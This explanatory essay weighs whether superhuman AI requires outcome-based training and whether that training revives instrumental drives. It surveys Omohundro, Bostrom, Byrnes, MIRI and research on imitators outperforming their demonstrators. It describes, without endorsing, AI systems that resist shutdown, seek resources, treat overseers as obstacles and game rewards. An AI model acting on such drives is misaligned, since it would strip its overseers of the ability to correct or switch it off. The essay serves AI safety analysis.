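# Does superhuman AI require training on outcomes, and would that bring back instrumental drives?

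## The argument that superhuman AI must be trained on outcomes

In the theory of AI risk, an instrumental drive is a tendency to seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources, influence or continued operation. Theorists of the 2000s and early 2010s expected every sufficiently intelligent machine to have such drives, whatever task its builders gave it. Much of the later worry about losing control of AI grew from that expectation.

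The language models of the early 2020s learned most of what they could do by predicting human writing, and they showed little sign of seeking power. Many researchers came to think that instrumental drives such as power-seeking arise when developers train a system by rewarding it for the results it gets, and not from intelligence itself. Critics answer that this training is the only way to make an AI better than people. If the critics are right, anyone who builds superhuman AI will bring the drives back.

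### The classical claim

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the claim its best-known early form. He defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" and expected them in advanced systems of any design. His conference talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess robot that picks whatever actions are most likely to win it games. The robot can't win once someone switches it off, so any action that leaves the plug within reach scores badly by its own measure. Taking more hardware scores well because it would improve the robot's play, and so does copying itself onto other machines. The robot would therefore protect itself and acquire resources even though nobody made either part of its goal.

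Omohundro used a theorem from economics to extend his argument from chess robots to AI in general. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. According to the theorem, an agent without such faults behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some fixed measure of outcomes. A machine that could rewrite its own code would have reason to remove these faults and then to protect the measure from tampering.

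Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include survival and keeping one's goals unchanged, since an agent whose goal changes will stop working towards the original one. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental aim without one, as people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

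Both arguments begin with an agent that already has a goal and chooses actions for their effect on it. Omohundro defined an intelligent system this way, and Bostrom took intelligence to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Neither asked what to expect of a system that got very good at prediction alone. Bostrom came closest when he remarked that a whole-brain emulation, being copied from a human template, might inherit the human's motives.

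*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the classical claim but questions how much it predicts, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

### Two ways to change a model

Imitation training adjusts a model so that its outputs match recorded examples. Suppose a training text reads "the cat sat on the m", the next letter is "a", and the model gives "a" a probability of 0.60. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to raise that probability to, say, 0.61. Training minimizes the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which here falls from 0.51 to 0.49. Repeating this over trillions of fragments of text produces a base model, whose demonstrators are all the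 people who wrote the text. Byrnes (2025) points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that this procedure is strange by human standards, because observing an "a" directly makes the model more likely to write "a". A person who hears a word learns to expect the sound, but to say it, the person has to want to and must send separate commands to the mouth.

Outcome-based training needs no recorded example. For example, a model might make four attempts at 17 times 24, showing its working each time. One attempt reaches the correct answer, 408, and earns a reward of 1, while the other three earn 0. In a common version of the method, the program subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each reward. It then makes every step of the successful attempt more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every step of the failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. Only the final answer is checked, so if the successful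 attempt included a lucky mistake or a look at the answer sheet, the update makes that more likely too.

Learning by trial and reward is usually called reinforcement learning, though the term also covers training on human ratings of a model's answers. Developers train commercial language models by imitation first, then with some mixture of rewards.

### Moving the blame from intelligence to training

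The relocation claim holds that instrumental drives come from outcome-based training, not from intelligence itself. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* (2026) attributes this to how each kind of training assigns credit. During imitation training, the text before the predicted word is fixed. No update reinforces the model for having written something earlier that made the current word easier to predict, so nothing pushes it towards actions such as gathering computers to improve its predictions. Outcome-based training credits each action for its contribution to the final reward, even if the action was useful only as preparation. Such preparation matters more in longer tasks. A pure predictor can still write like a power-seeker when the preceding text calls for it, but it is then imitating people in its training data.

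The behaviour of early chat models made this attractive. They were helpful and a bit bland, and Byrnes, who is otherwise very pessimistic, found it implausible that their niceness was hiding scheming. Even before those models, some people who worried about AI had not expected trouble from text prediction. A commenter in the forum thread *How would a language model become goal directed*, writing when GPT-5 was still hypothetical, said that no one expected power-seeking from a GPT system trained only to predict the next word. The fear was that developers would later combine such models with reinforcement learning.

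Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has put numbers on a moderate version. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, recalled the odds he had given at the start of 2024 for three ways that training might go catastrophically wrong:

- 5 to 10% for simply scaling up pretrained models;
- 10 to 15% for reinforcement learning that accidentally selects a bad persona;
- 20 to 25% for large amounts of outcome-based training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods.

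These are one researcher's judgements, and 5 to 10% is well above zero. They fit a relocation claim in which most of the danger comes from outcome-based training and some still comes from imitation. Newer models, which have had more reward training, are also less mild. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributed their bad behaviour mainly to poor reinforcement learning incentives in tasks that are hard to check.

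If the relocation claim is true, it leads almost directly to a safety plan of getting as far as possible with imitation and using rewards for results sparingly.

### The reply

The reply grants most of the relocation claim and denies that the plan can work. Laid out as premises, it goes like this.

1. A system trained only by imitation cannot exceed its demonstrators (the ceiling claim).
2. The only other source of superhuman performance is the optimization of outcomes.
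3. Training on outcomes produces instrumental drives.
4. Developers will pursue superhuman performance.

The argument therefore implies that the superhuman systems people actually build will have instrumental drives. This restores the old link between great capability and power-seeking, but bases it on engineering and commerce rather than on a law about minds. A vastly intelligent system without these drives may be possible, but the available ways of building superhuman AI would not produce one.

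Premises 1 and 2 also have supporters among researchers who want more training on outcomes. David Silver led much of the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they wrote that imitating humans "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics, and gave this as a reason to train on experience instead. They argued that a model trained on the thoughts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics by spirits, and that a machine would have to run experiments to get past such ideas, as people did.

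Silver and Sutton argue that training on human judgments limits an AI just as training on human examples does. A rater who scores a proposed move before seeing what it leads to will mark down good moves that look wrong. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the standard example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, which expert commentators took for a mistake but which helped AlphaGo win. Silver and Sutton propose using rewards from the environment itself, such as exam results, profit or measured carbon dioxide. People who accept premise 3 worry about this kind of reward.

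Move 37 is good evidence that outcome-based training can surpass human judgement, but much weaker evidence that only outcome-based training can. Researchers at the leading companies disagree about whether it is necessary. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that many at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

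Premise 4 needs the least defence. Kahn's list of organisations openly pursuing superintelligence includes Ineffable Intelligence (Silver's new company), Safe Superintelligence (which had raised $3 billion), Reflection AI and Meta's Superintelligence Labs.

### How superhuman?

How plausible the premises are depends on what "superhuman" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. It can mean better than the best human at some task, as Stockfish, the leading chess program, is at chess. It can mean better than all humans together. Or it can mean able to keep advancing without human input, which is roughly what Silver means by "an endlessly learning superintelligence", a phrase Kahn reports.

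Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a test for this last ability in the discussion under his 2026 essay, which is the fullest statement of the reply. Millions of AI systems would be sealed in a box with a virtual world inside and left for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they built new sciences. Humanity passed a test of this sort between 30,000 BC and now. An imitator trained on the work of every chemist might well outperform the best individual chemist and still fail this test.

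### Byrnes's either/or

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) begins by asking how a system could do something impressive, such as found a company and run it for years. Choosing actions at random would never work, so something must explain how the system finds the rare actions that do. Byrnes sees only two explanations that work in practice. One is consequentialism, meaning the system has something like desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation of people who already know what to do.

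On this view, searching for whatever means score well produces ruthlessness by default. If plans are scored by whether a human is happy, forcibly drugging the human becomes a candidate plan. Imitation does not produce ruthlessness by default, since most of the people being copied are not ruthless.

Byrnes attributes the abilities of today's language models almost entirely to imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2* he illustrated this with made-up numbers: the chance that a model produces a particular hard proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI ratings, and 30% after training on verifiable rewards, meaning automatic checks of the answer. Pretraining doubles the probability about 156 times, and everything afterwards doubles it about 8 times. Yet the last stage alone raises the success rate from 1% to 30%. The number of doublings is more relevant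 to where the model's knowledge came from, while the change in success rate is more relevant to what made it useful.

Byrnes then describes two possibilities. In the first, language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation and never get far beyond the human record, and some other kind of AI reaches superintelligence through consequentialism. In the second, somebody finds a way to push language models far beyond that record, which requires building in the full power of consequentialism. Either way, the superintelligent AI would be ruthless by default. Byrnes expects the first, with a system closer to the human brain that would learn a model of the world, learn to judge how well things are going, and plan accordingly. Gentle language models are therefore consistent with the argument, but they are also a weak test of it. Byrnes did name results that would be puzzling, the clearest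 being a model that was trained from scratch on verifiable rewards, with no pretraining, and turned out not to be ruthless.

Humans show that this is not a law, since they are consequentialist enough to have built an industrial civilization, yet most of them are not sociopaths. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts. He thinks an equivalent for machines probably exists, but that nobody yet knows how to build it. The claim in the essay's title therefore does not follow from premise 3, because a system could have instrumental drives and also scruples that restrain them, as most ambitious people do. One commenter, discussing language models, thought it more likely than not that developers would keep a decent character in place through continued training.

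The weakest step in the argument is the claim that there are only two explanations. When readers questioned it, Byrnes added conventional programming but doubted that it leads to superintelligence. He said that if another plausible route existed, many people would be working on it and others would have heard. That is a fair description of the state of the field, but it cannot show that the list is complete. One reader proposed letting a model think at great length and then training it on its best work. Byrnes expects errors to accumulate, for reasons that have to do with how a system continues to learn.

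Byrnes's "consequentialism" is also broader than outcome-based training. It includes planning programs, which search through possible actions while they run and may never have received a reward. In this form, premise 2 is that superhuman performance needs optimization of outcomes somewhere. Requiring that optimization to happen in training is a further step.

### MIRI's shorter route

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for two decades that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. Its paper *The Problem* (2025) reaches much the same conclusion as Byrnes, but its argument doesn't depend on how the system is trained. It describes solving problems over a long time horizon as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". It argues that finishing a large project takes skill at getting around obstacles and a disposition to keep going when plans are disrupted,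 and that people who might switch the system off or change its goal are obstacles too. MIRI adds that observers who found ChatGPT unambitious had usually also noticed that it was bad at long projects, but hadn't seen that the two were connected.

This claim is stronger than the four premises. If it is right, an imitator good enough to carry out a five-year engineering project would also have instrumental drives, and the ceiling claim would hardly matter. The relocation claim would then be a mistaken generalization from weak systems.

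*MIRI's "The Problem" hinges on diagnostic dilution* objects to inferring a machine's goals from what it does. MIRI's starting point justifies assuming only that a machine builds stadiums, not that building them is its goal. A machine with that goal might pave a continent. Whether a machine that simply builds stadiums would do the same depends on what produces its competence, so the training method still matters.

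MIRI gives Stockfish as an example, and correctly says that it plans ahead, adapts to every obstacle and never goes easy on an opponent. Stockfish is also about as close as anyone has come to building Omohundro's chess robot, but it has never resisted a user who closed the program, because it searches only over chess moves. Persistence at a task leads to a drive for resources or survival only when the system's options include acting on the world outside the task. What the reward depends on may therefore matter as much as whether the system is trained with one.

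### What "requires" means

The claim that superhuman AI requires training on outcomes could mean that such training is logically necessary, that it is necessary in practice, or merely that it takes fewer resources than the alternatives.

The claim that superhuman AI logically must be trained on outcomes is the easiest version to refute, since one possible counterexample is enough. For the modest sense of "superhuman", proofs that an imitator can outperform its demonstrators in certain settings already provide one. This doesn't affect most careful defenders of the argument, because their claim is practical. Silver and Sutton wrote "likely", and Byrnes wrote of answers that work in practice. They claim that no other method would produce superhuman AI with the data, computing power and time that anyone will have. To refute that, a critic needs a working alternative or at least a credible plan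 for one, which is much harder to provide for the sealed box than for beating the best human at one task.

If outcome-based training is only the cheapest route, the argument needs a stronger premise 4, that developers want superhuman performance and are unwilling to pay extra for a safer way to get it. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* defends a similar claim. A leading company might train for long tasks to speed up its own research. It might instead hold back and lose its lead to a rival that does not. Or it might hold back and advise the government on restrictions, which prove too weak to stop a third party. All of these end with a power-seeking system, but each depends on choices that a law, an agreement between companies or a large enough lead could change. If superhuman AI can't in practice be built without outcome-based training, spending more won't provide an alternative,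 and developers who want to avoid instrumental drives must either stop short of superhuman AI or learn how to train on outcomes without producing them.

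## Whether an imitator can outperform the people it imitates

The ceiling claim, that an imitator can't outperform its demonstrators, is right for one way of using a trained model and wrong for another, and a user can switch between the two by changing a single setting. The claim looks almost true by definition because a model trained to do what its demonstrators would do would seem able, at best, to match them.

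### Why an exact copy stays below its best source

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) states the question in a form that allows proofs. Several experts respond to the same inputs, such as chess positions. An expert's choices can vary, so one might play a certain move 70% of the time and another move 30% of the time. A reward function scores every possible output, and an expert's skill is their average score over a set of test inputs. The training data pairs each input with the output of one expert, picked at random with equal chances, and the model never sees the scores. *Transcendence* defines "transcendence" as the trained model achieving a strictly higher average score than the best single expert.

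They then assume a perfect student, with unlimited data and the capacity to fit any pattern. Imitation training leads such a student to reproduce the frequencies in its data. If one expert plays a move 70% of the time and the only other expert plays it 10% of the time, the student plays it 40% of the time. With k experts whose scores are R₁ to Rₖ, the student's score is therefore their plain average:

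score of the imitator = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k ≤ the highest of R₁, …, Rₖ

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the student can't beat the best expert. This is the paper's Proposition 1, the exact form of the ceiling claim. The student does worse than the best expert unless all the experts are equally good.

### Choosing the likeliest output

Proposition 1 applies to a model that picks outputs in proportion to their probabilities. Language models usually have a setting called temperature that changes this. A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature close to 0 makes the model choose its most likely output almost every time. Lowering the temperature requires no further training and no information about which outputs scored well.

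Suppose two chess players face positions with ten possible moves, exactly one of which is right. Player A always finds the right move in half of the positions and picks at random in the other half. Player B does the same with the halves swapped. If a right move scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each player averages 1.0 on one half and 0.1 on the other, or 0.55 overall.

In any position, one player knows the right move and the other guesses at random among ten moves. An exact imitator of both plays the right move with probability (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, so it scores 0.55, as Proposition 1 requires. It plays each of the nine wrong moves with probability 0.05, which makes the right move eleven times as likely as any wrong one in every position. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them, which raises the ratio to 121 to 1 and the score to 0.93. A model that always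 takes the likeliest move scores 1.0. This works without identifying which player knows the answer, because the random guesses are spread evenly over all ten moves and the informed player's choice always adds to the probability of the right one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator sampled at low temperature can outperform any number of experts who each master one part of the inputs and guess on the rest, provided the test covers at least two of those parts. One expert is enough if the errors are random. If someone plays the best move 80% of the time and otherwise moves at random, the best move is still their most likely one, so a copy that always picks the most likely move never errs. In general, an imitator can beat the best expert at some low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing its most likely output.

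They compare this to a majority vote among the experts. Each expert's vote is split among moves in proportion to how often they play them, so the winner can be a move that no expert plays most often. Suppose expert A plays one bad move 60% of the time and the right move 40% of the time, while expert B plays a different bad move 60% of the time and the right move 40%. When their votes are averaged, each bad move gets 30% and the right move wins with 40%.

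Votes can also go wrong when many experts make the same mistake. Suppose seven of ten experts fall for the same tempting mistake and three play the right move. An exact imitator is right 30% of the time, and at low temperature it is never right, which is worse than the average expert. If the seven had made seven different mistakes, the right move would have won with three votes.

### Imitating weak and strong chess players

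To test whether the effect occurs in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on human games from the chess site Lichess. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, one from players up to 1300, and one from players up to 1500. The models received no board, rules or ratings, and a model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five tries. The researchers measured each model's strength over 300 games against three settings of the chess engine Stockfish.

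At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. This was a large gain for the first model, because under the usual rating formula a player rated 500 points above their opponent takes about 95% of the points. The models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, and the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them.

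The gain came mainly from a few positions in each game. In games played by the model trained on the weakest players, Stockfish estimated the model's winning chances at 37.8% on average for moves sampled at the normal temperature and 40.0% for moves sampled at a temperature near zero. The average difference was small, but in some positions it was more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that weak players usually move sensibly but blunder in different ways.

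The developers of Maia, a family of chess networks that predict the moves of human players at a given level, had noticed a similar effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that every version played above its training level. They explained that the version trained on 1100-rated players plays something like a committee of those players, whose idiosyncratic mistakes tend to average out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives that version a Lichess blitz rating of 1487. But a Lichess profile page has shown the version trained on 1900-rated players at 1686, well below the level of those players. These figures are rough, because an online bot's rating drifts and depends on who chooses to play it.

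In a much larger experiment from October 2026, Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a 210-million-parameter network on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated 1800 or more. The network reached 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish when it always played the move it gave the highest probability. Badanin continued the training on 26 million games that included players rated 2200 or more, and the rating rose to 1890. From this network he made fourteen versions that each imitated one top player, including the former world champions Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. All fourteen were rated between 1850 and 1910. The version that came closest to the player it imitated, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, lost the most strength.

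| Imitator | Players it learned from | Its own rating | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 1000 | about 1500 | Lichess |
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 1300 | about 1500 | Lichess |
| Zhang and colleagues | up to 1500 | no gain over its sources | Lichess |
| Maia | 1100s | 1487 | Lichess blitz |
| Maia | 1900s | 1686 | Lichess blitz |
| Badanin | 1800 and above | 1837 | Stockfish |
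| Badanin | 2200 and above | 1890 | Stockfish |
| Badanin | one top player each | 1850 to 1910 | Stockfish |

Badanin's networks scored less than half the points against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, which Fischer or Kasparov would have been heavily favoured to beat. We can't tell exactly how much weaker the networks are than the players they imitate, because Stockfish's ratings don't translate directly into human ones. In chess, then, imitators have surpassed weak players but remain far below the strongest.

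Zhang and colleagues attribute the start of this pattern to diversity in the players' moves. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with noise added, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. To check, they measured how widely players' choices were spread in positions that came up often in the data. The spread shrank as the rating cap rose, as it should if the explanation is right. This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the measure misses most of the middle game and counts a choice between two good moves as diversity.

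A network of 50 million parameters can evidently play somewhat better than 1500, so network size is probably not the explanation. In Badanin's matches, his network beat the model trained on players up to 1500 by a margin worth 363 rating points, but beat Chess-GPT, a network of the same size that also reads game records character by character, by only 166.

For grandmasters, a likelier cause of the shortfall is that a game record contains the moves but not the calculation behind them. Badanin's networks choose a move without looking ahead, so they have to find in one step a move that a grandmaster found by considering many lines of play. Proposition 1 excluded this kind of failure by assuming that the student has unlimited capacity and data. Real imitators can perform well below the ceiling, especially when the demonstrators think hard before they act.

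### Why the errors have to differ

Adding more demonstrators helps much less when their mistakes are related. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the formula. Let each of N voters be right with probability p, and let ρ be the average correlation between one voter being right and another being right. The variance of the share of correct votes is

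p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is zero, the variance shrinks towards zero as voters join, and a group whose members are right more than half the time becomes almost certain to reach the right answer. If ρ is positive, the variance levels off at p(1 − p)ρ. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred voters reduce the variance about as much as five independent voters would, and a million voters reduce it hardly any further.

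Chess players share many of their errors. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, found a recognizable style of play at each level. If weak play were just good play with random blunders mixed in, as the group had thought possible, nobody could have predicted the blunders. But even when a player made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time. Low temperature can't remove an error that the model correctly predicts most players of that level will make.

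Language models share even more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to fifteen models and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all fifteen was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their mistakes. Models learn from overlapping collections of text, which probably makes them more alike than independent human experts are, although experts in a field have often read the same textbooks.

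In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues varied how much five artificial experts differed from one another. Each expert sorted data points into ten classes using its own distorted version of the correct rule, and a simple model learned from their labels. The model beat the best expert when the distortions differed widely and the temperature was low. Lowering the temperature also improved the answers of real language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, to questions about Wikipedia passages. This shows that a lower temperature removes noise from text models too, but the researchers did not compare the models with the individual people who wrote their training text.

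### Denoising, selection and generalization

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform every person it imitates. Denoising is the voting effect. In selection, the model answers each question as the people who know about it would. In generalization, it combines knowledge that no single person has all of.

They tested all three on an invented world, so that a model could not already know the answers. They took a network of real facts from Wikidata, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links between them, and replaced the names with made-up ones. Simulated experts, each believing some true and some false facts, wrote paragraphs such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." They then trained a language model on these paragraphs and asked it to complete facts.

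In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. With a hundred experts who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature zero. At a temperature of 1, it was about as accurate as the experts. For each fact, about twenty experts give the correct name and the other eighty give many different wrong ones, so the correct name is the most common answer, which the model picks at temperature zero.

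Selection needs data in which experts write more about the subjects they know best. Proposition 1 assumed that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question, but lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each score 1.0 in their own field and 0.1 in the other's, for an average of 0.55, and each wrote 90% of the text on their own field. An exact imitator scores 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 on both subjects, which beats both experts' average at a temperature of 1, without any voting. If the two wrote equally about both subjects, the imitator would score 0.55. If each wrote only 10% of the text on their own field, it would score 0.19.

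Abreu and colleagues state the requirement for two experts as a theorem. For each test question, they multiply two differences, expert A's score minus expert B's and A's share of the writing on that question minus B's. The average of these products must be positive, which means that the expert who knows more about a subject tends to write more about it. In their experiment, they divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a few areas of competence. Even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy. Its accuracy fell when experts wrote more outside their own areas.

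Published writing meets this condition only in some subjects. Cunningham (2023) pointed out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that an imitator will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but also questions about astrology like an astrologer. On conspiracy theories and some political disputes, the people who write most may be among the least accurate. An imitator of everything written on such a subject would do worse than the average person.

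Generalization is the hardest to achieve. The researchers asked two-step questions, such as who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. One expert knew the place of death and another knew who governed it, so no expert could have answered alone. To teach the model the format, the researchers included in the training data up to 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both halves. The model, a version of Meta's LLaMA with a billion parameters, then answered 34% of the cross-expert questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing the most common name of the right type. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the result to 37%. When the model learned to write down the intermediate answer first, it scored more than 60%.

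Abreu and colleagues also offer a theory of why this works. A learner could memorize every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and a rule for chaining them. If learning favors the simplest solution that fits the data, the learner will switch to chaining once the two-step examples outnumber the single facts by more than a fixed margin, set by the complexity of the rule. The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so chaining was already simpler unless that margin was large. The model had learned almost all the single facts, so it would have answered nearly every question if it had fully adopted chaining, but training apparently moved it only part of the way.

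When the model writes down the intermediate step, each half of the answer is something that one expert knows, so the model needs only selection, twice in a row. Imitators may be able to produce much of what looks like insight across fields this way, as a chain of steps, each of which some expert knows.

A more recent chess experiment shows the same mixture of success and failure when a model meets a gap in its training. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models that read complete games but never practised predicting replies to check, when a player must rescue the king at once. One such model put about half of its probability on illegal moves that ignored the check. But among the legal replies, it ranked the human's move first in 64% of positions, against 68% for a model with full training and 30% by chance. From general chess training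 it had learned most of what it needed to choose a good reply, but little of the rule that it had to respond to the check. It picked up the rule quickly once the missing practice was restored. Less than 1% of the training text that a new model would have needed was enough to move a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check.

### Skills that none of the demonstrators has

Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover skill discovery. Discovery would mean finding a method or concept that appears nowhere in the data, as when someone first treated zero as a number. Generalization already yields answers that no expert could give, but in their experiment the training text contained every expert's facts and tens of thousands of examples of how to chain two facts. The model had to apply a method it had been shown to new combinations of those facts.

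People who defend the ceiling claim mostly have discovery in mind. In Silver and Sutton's example, the belief in spirits is an error that everyone shares. Denoising would make a model more confident about spirits, selection would direct it to the leading authorities on spirits, and generalization would combine what different authorities believed about them. Byrnes's sealed-box test is also about discovery. Silver, Sutton and Byrnes could accept every result in this area so far without giving up their position.

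Little evidence bears directly on discovery. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) shows that, in small artificial tasks, a transformer can compute rules absent from its training data. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out discovery, but whether ordinary training on human text would produce it remains open. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) found that small language models could not discover zero unaided, though tens or hundreds of examples helped a great deal.

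### How far the ceiling moves

The ceiling claim is false as worded in the four-premise argument. A system trained only by imitation can outperform every one of its demonstrators. It is enough that the demonstrators make different mistakes, or that people write mostly about what they know.

Whether an imitator counts as outperforming people depends on the standard of comparison. Cunningham separates a machine that beats the best person overall from one that beats, on each question, whoever is best at that question. A machine can meet the first standard fairly easily by reducing noise and combining expertise, but the second is much harder. In the example of the two chess players, the low-temperature imitator scores 1.0, but so would a coach who could consult both players and always knew which one to believe. Cunningham thought that to meet the second standard, a machine would have to interpolate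 between people's knowledge, make better assumptions about the world than people do, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words. In 2023 he had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no human could.

Denoising by voting can't produce an answer that no expert would have given, because the most likely output of an averaged model is always one that some expert gives at least as often as the averaged model does. Zhang and colleagues likewise say their results offer no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. Lowering the temperature suppresses choices like AlphaGo's move 37.

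However, this limit applies to single choices, and long tasks consist of many. If every demonstrator gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, each would complete a hundred-step task without a mistake in about 0.6% of attempts. A model that reliably took the step people most often take would complete it every time, provided the steps stayed close to situations covered by its training data. So an imitator might carry out very long projects at a superhuman level without having any ideas new to people.

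A far weaker version of the premise would survive, which is that imitation cannot take a system beyond what can be derived from its demonstrators' combined knowledge. Nobody knows how much an imitator could achieve within that limit, because no person or committee has ever combined everything that people have written. It could include many useful results whose parts are already known in separate fields. The weaker premise is still a reason to doubt that an imitator could keep advancing science on its own, but it does not show that beating the best human at a task requires training on outcomes.

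## Imitating what people know and imitating how they learn

In a 2026 essay, Byrnes defended a stronger form of the ceiling claim, that an imitator can combine what people know but cannot copy how they learned it. He argued that nobody can teach a model by imitation how to keep learning.

This ability is usually called continual learning. Byrnes uses the term for the kind of learning that can turn a fifteen-year-old into a world expert after twenty years in a profession. His other examples are AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that started from random play and became an expert by playing against itself, and humanity, which invented mathematics and science without anyone supplying the answers. People who work on language models often treat continual learning more narrowly, as a problem of memory. If a chatbot forgets what its user explained yesterday, they would fix that with a file of notes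 or a longer context (the text a model can take in at once). Byrnes doubts that any system of notes could replace twenty years in a profession.

Byrnes applies this to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's description of future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines a shorter version of his sealed-box test, in which such a data centre is sealed for the equivalent of a hundred years. He expects that human geniuses would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy in that time, but that language models with fixed weights would not, however long their contexts. He thinks future models might match the humans over a single minute, because people also need longer than that to build a new concept.

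### Copying a learner with fixed weights

Byrnes's main example is the deep Q network, a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. It starts learning Breakout with random weights and gets better over a million rounds. A transformer is trained on the whole history to predict the network's next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it play. Byrnes thinks the transformer won't keep improving over another ten million moves until it plays in ways that weren't in its training data, even if its context is long enough to hold all those moves.

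The teacher improved by changing its weights, and each change built on the ones before. The frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads. To keep improving as the teacher would have, it would have to reproduce in its activations the effect of millions of changes to the teacher's weights.

A reader of the essay stated the limit more exactly. A transformer passes each fragment of text through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The number of successive weight updates it can simulate in one pass is therefore at most proportional to the number of layers, whatever the length of the context. A model with a hundred layers could simulate roughly a hundred updates, whereas the Atari player made a million. Byrnes accepts that models can do a little of this, and cites 2022 work by von Oswald and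 colleagues on how a transformer can imitate a few steps of weight updating while it reads.

Imitating a learning process is still possible in principle. Solomonoff induction is an idealized learning method that tests every possible computer program against the data. Given the Atari history, it would find the deep Q network's program, which would continue learning when run. But the method needs unlimited computing power. Training a transformer searches only the functions a transformer can compute and ends with whichever fits the data best.

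Byrnes thinks it would be impractical for developers to widen the search to learning algorithms in general, because testing each candidate means running it at scale. He says even the ambitious searches in the literature choose among options that take about 100 bits to specify, far fewer than the source code of a learning algorithm takes. The only practical way to find out what a learning program does after millions of steps is to run it for millions of steps, which is running the program rather than imitating it.

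Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person, Joe, as he is today, and also as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate how Joe learns during that month, or at least not in a way that would carry over to a field nobody has invented.

Two of the objections to this argument seem to me to narrow it considerably.

One is that the limit applies to any transformer with frozen weights, however its developers trained it. Byrnes agrees that reward training can't teach a frozen model to keep learning either. If so, a developer who switches from imitation to rewards and then freezes the weights still has the same problem.

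The other objection is that an imitator's weights need not stay frozen. Developers could write down a broad family of learning algorithms and use imitation to find the one that behaves most like a human learner. That system would keep improving by updating its weights, but its learning algorithm would have been chosen by imitation. Byrnes accepted this in principle but left open whether anyone could write down a family that includes human learning.

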